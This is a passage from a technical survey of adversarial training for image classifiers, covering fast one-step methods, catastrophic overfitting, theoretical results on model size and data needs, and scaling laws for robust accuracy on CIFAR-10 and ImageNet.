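Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that TRADES increases the computation by a factor of 1.3 with one attack step, but only 1.08 with ten. The extra work on the unaltered pictures stays the same as attack steps are added, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. Bartoldson and colleagues' count implies a larger factor of about 1.17 for ten steps (27 against 23). The figures differ partly because Debenedetti and colleagues count each backward pass as two forward passes,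 which raises their estimate of the attack's computation. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that their code computes one set of scores twice.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks. The choice between TRADES and the plain loss mattered a lot when they trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and less when they added a million computer-generated ones.

### Reusing the gradient

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that an ordinary weight update already computes gradients almost all the way back to the image. Extending the backward pass to the pixels takes little extra computation, so one pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the attack. Their "free" method updates both at once.

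One attack step per weight update is too weak, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the perturbation δ builds up over those m steps. To keep the total work the same, it cuts the number of passes through the dataset by a factor of m. Each new batch starts from the δ left over from the last one.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training, while training with 7-step PGD took 5,418 minutes. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the free-trained network classified 46.8% of pictures correctly, against 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. On clean pictures it was slightly less accurate, at 86.0% against 87.3%. Repeating batches does some harm by itself, since networks trained without any attack also became less accurate as m increased.

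Free training sacrificed more accuracy on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it took 50 hours on a machine with four P100 GPUs and reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Training with 2-step PGD took 174 hours but reached 36.3%, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Even so, free training made robust ImageNet training feasible for a group with a single workstation.

### One step from a random start

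Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that a network trained on the one-step attack FGSM had no resistance to PGD. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter suspected that free training avoided this problem because its attacks don't start from a zero perturbation. They returned to FGSM, but started it from a random point within the budget of 8/255, took a step of 10/255, and clipped the result to the budget.

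Replacing the zero start with a random start and a larger step raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts from 0.00% to 46.1%. Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and used a solver to prove for how many digits no attack within a budget of 0.1 could change how the network classified them. The solver proved this for 96.8% of digits with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training, so the robustness was not an effect of weak tests.

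The paper is best known for its fast training method. It reports reaching 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes with one RTX 2080 Ti, a GPU made for gaming PCs. The table gives the minutes each method needed on that GPU, first with the public code from earlier papers and then with Wong and colleagues' faster setup.

| Training method | Earlier code | Faster setup |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 4,966 | 17.5 |
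| Free, m = 8 | 674 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | – | 6.3 |

Most of the speedup came from changes unrelated to the attack. The faster setup used a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic, and a learning rate (the size of each weight update) that rises and then falls, so PGD training needed 10 epochs instead of 205. Together, these changes made 7-step training 284 times faster. Replacing the seven attack steps with one then sped up training by a further factor of less than three.

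The time per epoch is also a check on the K + 1 rule. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 with one-step training and 104.9 with 7-step training. If free training takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training, then one-step and 7-step training took about 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as ordinary training, close to the 2 and 8 given by the rule.

One-step training is as effective as PGD training only for reaching 45% robust accuracy, although Wong and colleagues describe it as just as effective without that limit. When they trained for longer, 7-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti chips, and free training took 52 hours. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but one-step training had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% against 64.4%.

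### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail abruptly. When Wong and colleagues increased the step from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell back to 0.00%, although clean accuracy was 86%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Stopping at the first sign of overfitting preserved some robustness, but robust accuracy was only 40.4%.

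A one-step attack tests only one point for each picture, usually near the edge of the budget. Training can therefore lower the loss at that point but leave it high closer to the picture, where a multi-step attack will find it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern when they tested a collapsed network with one-step changes of different sizes. Accuracy was high for a change of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, whereas a robust network should do better on smaller changes. They call this epsilon overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the failure as related to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the content of the picture.

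Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch. In one run of plain FGSM training, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights at short intervals. Over the 100 batches around the collapse:

- Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
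- Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine similarity between the one-step attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

By the end, the training attack had almost no effect, so the network was essentially training on ordinary images, which would explain why its clean accuracy rose. A weak test would have missed the collapse, because robust accuracy measured with 3-step PGD rose to 86%.

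Pan then asked why training doesn't repair the damage. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones, and the robustness of this average stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan blended the two sets of weights in different proportions. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, its slope barely pushes the weights back towards the average.

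The proposed remedy is to check accuracy under 10-step PGD after every epoch and, if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best, reset the weights to their running average. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked pictures. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none of the four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

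The remedy is sensitive to the reset threshold. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch too late, when the average had also drifted, and ended at 7.94%. Resets can't fix plain FGSM training, because its average drifts too. The four successful runs are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

### Fast methods under equal conditions

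Papers on fast training often use different networks and schedules, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao re-implemented more than twenty methods and used each to train the same network on the same schedule, without extra images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, given as means ± standard deviations over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Minutes |
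|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |

NuAT and LIET are newer one-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked pictures, and LIET is designed to keep information about the correct label out of the attack pattern. The benchmark uses averaged weights for the fast methods, which exaggerates their large lead in robustness over PGD training without averaging. Compared with PGD with averaging, they are about half a point less robust but train in well under half the time, which is a good trade-off on CIFAR-10.

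Results don't always carry over to other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET reached 19.9% in 3.2 hours and PGD with averaging reached 19.8% in 7.9 hours, while NuAT reached only 10.2%. Results for one-step training from a random start also vary widely between runs, so a developer who trains only once could easily get a bad one.

### SORA and the cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods need a lot of hidden tuning. A method may need different settings for each dataset and network to avoid collapse, and published training times normally cover only the final run. Based on the training times in Pan and Yao's benchmark, three runs of LIET would take longer than one run of PGD. PGD training needs some tuning too, but a long search for settings that work can cancel out the time a fast method saves.

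In Pan's own method, for example, one penalty term has a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The same weight gave 11.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and Pan had to lower it to 1.25 to reach 27.15%.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the attack's step size during training and keeps all its other settings fixed. It compares the slopes g at the random starting point with the slopes g′ at the attacked picture. The weight update can supply g′ at almost no extra cost, as in free training. From these SORA computes

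v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the slopes. If the slopes haven't changed, v is 1, and the loss is rising in a straight line. If v is 0.5, half of the steepness has gone by the end of the step, and on a smoothly curving loss the peak would be about twice as far away as the step went. SORA therefore sets the largest allowed step to

α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

with α₀ = 0.02 and an upper limit of twice the budget. In brightness levels, v = 0 gives a step of about 5, v = 0.5 gives about 10, and anything above 0.68 gives the maximum of 16. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and α*, so that the network can't adapt to one size. To avoid extra passes, SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches.

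On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, a one-step method that uses larger random starts and performs well on CIFAR-10, reached 1.9%. Removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. But on CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptation contributed little. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, SORA had a modest lead over N-FGSM, with 18.6% against 15.5%.

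The rival methods used settings from earlier papers, which puts them at a disadvantage on unfamiliar data. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings. For some methods they found none that worked on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that worked did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. The second problem wouldn't affect a developer with only one dataset, but they would still have to spend computing time on the search.

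### Training without input gradients

All the methods described so far compute gradients with respect to the input pixels. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids this by using the forward pass to find the directions to which the network is sensitive.

Their method applies to networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. (They rewrite max-pooling layers, common in image networks, in this form.) For a layer with values z, ReLU gives (z + |z|)/2. Since |z| has the same length as z, a mirror reflection can turn one into the other. Such a mapping is called a Householder reflection, and it lets one write

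ReLU(z) = z − v(vᵀz)

where v is a vector of length 1 pointing along z − |z|. The non-linear part of the layer is then a correction along a single direction. For z = (3, −4), ReLU gives (3, 0), so the correction is (0, 4).

The method passes each layer's correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result, φ, estimates how that layer's non-linearity affects the class scores. Training then multiplies φ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the scores, and penalises the network if this changes its answer. The method doesn't search for a worst case, and each update needs only one backward pass. The corrections also don't depend on each other, so the method avoids PGD's long chain of steps.

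Johnson and Rim found that an epoch of PGD training on MNIST takes about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds on an RTX 3090 GPU, where K is the number of PGD steps. An epoch of their method takes 12.7 seconds, about as long as PGD training with 2.8 steps. This is 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD training, but it takes more than twice as long as ordinary training. The method's running time also grows with the number of layers, so it would lose some of its speed advantage on a deep network.

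The robustness results are less impressive. Johnson and Rim limit the length of the change to a fraction of the picture's own length. At 2%, even an undefended network classified 98.63% of attacked digits correctly, so attacks of this size did little damage. Their network scored 98.97%, about the same as networks trained with 3-step PGD (98.96%) and 40-step PGD (99.02%). At 7.5%, the limit used in training, their network scored 94.9% and the 3-step network 96.2%. At 15%, the scores were 60.3% and 72.5%.

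Three PGD steps take almost the same time as Johnson and Rim's method, so for now they are the better choice at any perturbation budget where the attack substantially reduces accuracy. Johnson and Rim also chose their network from 25 random starts, and the time per epoch doesn't include that search. They tested only MNIST and don't claim that the method works on larger images.

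## Why do robust models tend to be larger?

Adversarial training tends to work better on larger networks, which take more computation both to train and to run. Very small networks can fail to learn anything when trained against a strong attack. Theorists have proved that, for some tasks, a robust classifier must be larger or more complex than one that is merely accurate. However, their proofs cover specific settings and don't establish how large a practical image classifier has to be.

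### The same training at different widths

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, doubling the width each time. The smallest had 2 filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer, 4 in its second and then a layer of 64 units, for a total of about 13,000 parameters. Small networks like this could learn to read digits with ordinary training, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every picture.

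A network that gives the same answer for every picture is wrong on about 90% of digits, but no attack can change its answer. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 on every picture, attacked or not. A network too small to get its loss under attack below 2.3 therefore gets its lowest loss by giving these same probabilities for every picture.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated from the published graph that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reaches roughly 95% at about 3 million.

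On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard network with a version ten times as wide, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A layer whose input and output are both ten times wider has 100 times as many weights and needs 100 times as many multiplications per picture.

| Training | Test pictures | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary | Attacked with PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
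| PGD | Unaltered | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD | Attacked with FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD | Attacked with PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The extra width mostly helped accuracy on unaltered pictures, which PGD training lowered by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. Robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points, which is very little for about a hundred times the computation.

The difference was much larger on the training pictures, where the average loss under attack was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. The wide network had enough capacity to fit nearly all the attacked pictures it trained on, but most of this gain didn't carry over to new pictures.

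Widening a network does little for its robustness without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that widening a normally trained network raised its accuracy against one-step attacks from 27.5% to 32.7%, but the wide network still misclassified more than 96% of PGD-attacked pictures. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a similar test with Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack and concludes that extra capacity alone brings no real robustness.

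### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why robust models need more capacity. An ordinary classifier has to put each training picture on the correct side of a boundary. A robust one also has to put every allowed alteration of that picture on the same side, and these altered pictures fill a box around the original.

Suppose pictures have only two pixels, with cats at (0, 0) and (6, 6) and a dog at (3, 0). A straight line can separate the cats from the dog. Now let an attacker change each value by up to 1. The three boxes don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but no straight line can separate them:

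- The attacker can move the cats to (1, −1) and (7, 5).
- If a straight line has both of these points on its cat side, every point between them is on that side too, including (2.5, 0.5).
- But (2.5, 0.5) is also an allowed change to the dog, so the classifier gets it wrong.

Two lines are enough for the boundary. For example, a classifier could answer "dog" only when the first value is between 1.5 and 4.5. Real datasets have many more pictures, each with thousands of values, so the boundary may need many more bends.

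Networks don't necessarily learn such a boundary even when they could. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), three small networks of different widths and depths were trained on a two-class toy problem, and all three learned boundaries simpler than robustness required. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, was much more robust. Its rule is very simple, but it has to store all the training data.

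### Tasks where no simple classifier is robust

The two-pixel example can be made into a theorem. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, described tasks where a simple classifier can be accurate but only a more complex one can be robust.

The first task has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input value independently equals the class with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. A simple classifier here means a linear one, such as one that adds up all the values. With 100,000 values, the sum favours the correct class by 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so this classifier is almost never wrong.

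If a classifier adds up 100,000 values, each +1 or −1, an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can shift the total by 50,000, which easily reverses the answer. Random noise of the same maximum size typically shifts the total by only about 90. Nakkiran proved that under attack, the error rate of every linear classifier stays above a fixed level, however many inputs there are. A slightly more complex classifier undoes the attack completely by rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding.

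The task also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but only among linear classifiers. A linear classifier that uses a single input is right just 51% of the time, but an attacker with this budget can never change its output. Adding more inputs makes it more accurate but also easier to attack. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may also come from the kind of classifier people use rather than from the task itself.

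Rounding takes little computation, so this example doesn't show that robust classifiers must be slow, but the second task does. Its input is a string of bits z plus one extra number that reveals the answer, g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the extra number. An attacker can erase that number within the budget, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits. Nakkiran chose g so that any program that takes less than exponential time does barely better than guessing. Robust classification is therefore extremely slow, even when the perfect classifier is already known.

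Nakkiran accepts that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. A more realistic version would use a g that is too hard only for neural networks of a certain size. Whether photographs contain anything similar is an open question, but ordinary networks may well rely on some easy, fragile clues that a robust network cannot use.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers a much wider range of models, including most neural networks, and gives a number of parameters. It is about a model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. For example, a model might give each picture a score and use the sign of the score as its answer. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move a picture with a score of 1 by at least 1 to change the answer, but if the constant is 28, a distance of 1/28 could be enough.

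For a model f with p parameters, trained on n examples with d input values each, the law is

Lip(f) ≥ C · √(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. C depends on how closely the model fits its training data. The law has three main assumptions:

- The parameters have a reasonable size, and a small change to them changes the output only slightly.
- The data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of them is nearly constant. This holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and for mixtures of such distributions.
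- The labels are partly random, and the model fits the training data more closely than this noise should allow. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.

When a model has as many parameters as training examples, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that is 28. Lowering the bound to about 1 takes nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples. Each halving of the bound takes four times as many parameters.

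The proof compares how unlikely a good fit is with how many models are available. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry makes its output nearly constant, so the chance that it matches random +1 and −1 labels on all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
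3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also show that roughly nd parameters are enough to fit the training data smoothly. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so one can store every training example and put a smooth bump of the right height at each one, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. This construction only memorises the training data, so it doesn't show that a network of that size will classify new pictures well.

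The law applies however the developer found the parameters, so training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid it. The law concerns the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to how much computation inference takes, because each weight in a convolutional network counts as one parameter but is used at many places in the picture.

Later work has changed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the second assumption and finds that on the order of n parameters may then be enough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for some data whose extreme values are too frequent for isoperimetry, but needs an extra condition on capacity. The factor of d therefore depends on how the data are distributed, and nobody knows exactly which of these conditions real photographs meet.

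### From MNIST to ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But most combinations of pixel values don't look like digits, so the pictures may vary in far fewer than 784 ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts about 1 million to 10 million parameters.

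The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. This range overlaps the one the law predicts, and the law is much more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which predicts tens of thousands. The match is still loose, because the predicted range spans a factor of ten and the estimates of MNIST's dimension that Bubeck and Sellke cite are only slightly above 10.

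The experiments also measured something different from what the law describes. The law relates how well a model fits its training data to its Lipschitz constant, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new pictures under attack. The law also applies to changes limited in overall length, while the experiments limited the change to each pixel.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. They based this on 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each, and on a guess that the effective dimension was about a hundred times smaller than 200,000. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

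The estimated parameter count depends on the guess about the data's dimension. One study that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts ImageNet's dimension at about 40. Multiplying that by ImageNet's 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. They doubt that such dimension estimates carry over directly, because data packed into a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions. The ImageNet figure is best read as an interesting hypothesis.

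### More data

A robust model may also need more training examples, and a larger network can't make up for missing ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of Gaussian data centred on opposite points. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier there, but a robust one needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input dimensions and the limit on the attack's size is fixed. With far fewer examples, no learning method does better than guessing under attack, whatever the model's size or the method's running time.

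Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a random variation of about 5. A learner who sees one example can use its values as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a typical variation of 2,600, so errors are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 can therefore shift the score by about 0.25 × 4 × 10,000 = 10,000, enough to cancel the average margin.

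Averaging 100 examples removes most of this noise. The weights shrink to about 1 in size while the lead stays at 10,000, so the same attack shifts the score by only 2,500.

A shortage of data probably explains much of what happened to the wide CIFAR-10 network. Schmidt and colleagues trained a similar network that classified attacked training pictures almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test pictures right. In their tests on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did as they added training pictures.

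The need for data depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every value is +1 or −1, like Nakkiran's first task. On such data, a classifier that first rounds each value can learn to be robust from a single example. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust, even though it also reduced the network's capacity. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

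### A longer search

Finding a robust classifier may take too much computation, even when one exists and there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task where this happens. A simple linear classifier learns the task quickly if there is no attacker, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn it robustly. But for any method of a certain broad type, the number of steps needed to learn it robustly grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

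The methods in question learn only from averages over the data, such as the average slope of the loss. They include gradient descent and most other standard training methods. They fail on this task because the robust difference between the classes lies in a few randomly chosen directions. The two classes are far apart along those directions but share many simple averages, so the averages help very little in finding them.

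A method that doesn't rely on averages could in principle do better. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), closed most of this gap with a task for which no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Such a classifier does exist, and it can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

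A hard search makes training slow, but the classifier it finds could be quick to run. Training on more data also takes longer. Only the need for a larger or more complex classifier directly slows every answer. Both hard tasks are artificial, and adversarial training on photographs does find partly robust networks in a reasonable time.

### The sample-complexity proofs of 2026

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) proved that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Slightly earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved the main case, where some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors under attack.

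The number of examples depends on the family's VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. To get an error rate under attack of at most r, with a probability of failure of at most δ, a learner needs on the order of

(v + ln(1/δ)) / r

examples. Ordinary learning has the same formula. The best earlier bound for robust learning could grow exponentially with v.

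A single robustly trained model can't always achieve this, even with unlimited data. The new method trains many models on random subsets of the examples and takes a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool each model separately, but to change the vote they need one change that fools at least half of the models at once.

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove each training example in turn and check whether a vote of models trained without it fails on some change to it. Any model trained on the example gets that change right. Models that make the same r mistakes must therefore all have been trained without the same r examples, and only one random subset in 2ʳ leaves out all r. A family with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes to avoid this limit, so the vote fails on at most 60v of the examples, however many there are.

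This is consistent with the findings of Schmidt and colleagues, who studied one kind of data that is exceptionally easy to learn without an attacker. Linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the worst-case formula gives on the order of a million training examples for an error rate of 1%. In their Gaussian case, robustness raises the number of examples needed from one to about a hundred, still far below a million.

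The proofs also assume that each training run finds the most robust model possible for its subset, which Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed can be infeasible. They compare the result only with the best classifier in the chosen family, so the guarantee is of little use if no member of the family is robust, as with linear classifiers in Nakkiran's first task.

The vote itself can take a lot of computing. Montasser proved that for some families with VC dimension v, a learner needs up to 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs, no matter how much data it has. That is 2,047 runs for a VC dimension of 10, although many common families need far fewer. The runs can happen in parallel, but all the resulting models must then run on every input. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting may be another way to get the capacity of a single larger network.

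### Do the theorems explain today's model sizes?

The law of robustness assumes that the model memorises noise, so its lower bound doesn't apply if a developer prevents this by stopping training early. Bubeck and Sellke point this out themselves, and mention experiments in which early stopping made adversarially trained networks more robust.

The effect of extra data is another reason to be cautious about applying the law. If the number of training examples (n) rises and the number of parameters (p) stays the same, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises, so more data should make a smooth fit harder. But extra pictures account for most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10. The law probably doesn't apply there because a network trained on millions of extra pictures no longer fits the noise in them.

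A WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, a common design with about 36 million parameters, is a useful test. Its developers trained it with 20 million extra computer-generated images. Even with an effective dimension of only 10, nd would be about 200 million, more than five times the parameter count, yet the network reaches 67.73% robust accuracy. The best network of 2023 had roughly seven times as many parameters, was trained with more extra images, and reached 71.07%.

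Larger models also seem to resist other kinds of attack better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found lower attack success rates for larger models across 36 image classifiers, but architecture and the quality of the training data mattered more than scale alone. The theorems make it plausible that some robust models have to be large, but finding out how large takes experiments that vary model size, data and training time separately.

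## How much robustness does extra computation buy?

On CIFAR-10, ten times as much training computation now adds about two or three percentage points of robust accuracy, and each further tenfold increase is likely to add less. Gains on ImageNet have been larger and have come mostly from enlarging the model and the training set together. Much of the evidence comes from scaling studies, in which researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict how robust a model trained with more computation would be.

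### 320 models and a nearly flat curve

Debenedetti and colleagues spent more than 10,000 GPU hours on their 320 CIFAR-10 models. They used WideResNets, the convolutional design most common in this field, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps (1 to 10) and the length of training (100 or 400 epochs), and trained with or without a million computer-generated images. They then divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, took the model with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a curve to those models:

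robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

Using ten times as many FLOPs multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95, so the same tenfold increase would take about nine times as much electricity.

The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. According to the formula, getting from there to 70% would take about four million times as much computation. But the formula's exponent is rounded to 0.01, so its unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015, and the multiple could be anywhere from about 25,000 to more than ten trillion. The fit is also loose (R² = 0.76, where 1 would be perfect), and the models' training computation varies only by a factor of about 100.

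Other groups had already passed 70% with far less computation than this. The largest WideResNet in the study, trained for 400 epochs with a million generated images, reached 59.92%. An earlier paper had reported 63.58% for the same setup, and Debenedetti and colleagues couldn't explain why their result was lower. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 70.69% for a network of the same design and size after 2,000 epochs. Its developers used 50 million generated images. The formula predicts a gain of about one point from five times as much training, but the gain was at least seven.

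The nearly flat curve is therefore best read as showing what happens when a developer adds computation without adding much data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with computation among the models trained on generated images.

### A formula that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used nearly every image only once per training run so that the results would reflect the value of new images.

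The researchers also varied how realistic the images were. Most came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. Fewer steps give worse pictures. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.5, after 5 steps, down to 1.65, from the best generator.

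With the constants filled in, their main formula for the loss on attacked test pictures is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The three terms are:

- **6.69 / N^0.24**, the loss due to the model's limited size. Halving it takes about 18 times as many parameters.
- **B / D^0.23**, the loss due to the limited number of images. Halving it takes about 20 times as many images.
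- **E**, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited images of the same quality.

Image quality affects the last two terms:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images raise E, the floor that no amount of scaling can get below, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 to 0.67 at an FID of 6.79. They also lower B, which leaves less for additional images to remove.

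A straight line converts this loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is a good test of the formula because it is larger than any they used for the fit. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which sum to 0.695 and give a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. The network also trained on some real photographs, which may have helped.

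### What the next tenfold increase would add

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The constant is much larger because convolutional networks reuse each weight across the image and adversarial training adds the attack steps. The 73.71% network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train.

If image quality is high, the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase parameters and images at about the same rate. Ten times the computation then allows roughly three times as many of each and removes about 24% of the loss that scaling can remove. For the 73.71% network, that is a gain of about 2.4 percentage points. The next tenfold increase would add about 1.8 points, and the one after that about 1.4.

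Wu and colleagues provide a separate check with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They trained two sizes of model on CIFAR-10, with 50 million generated images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The relative training times below follow from the speeds they measured.

| Model | Epochs | Relative training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
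|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

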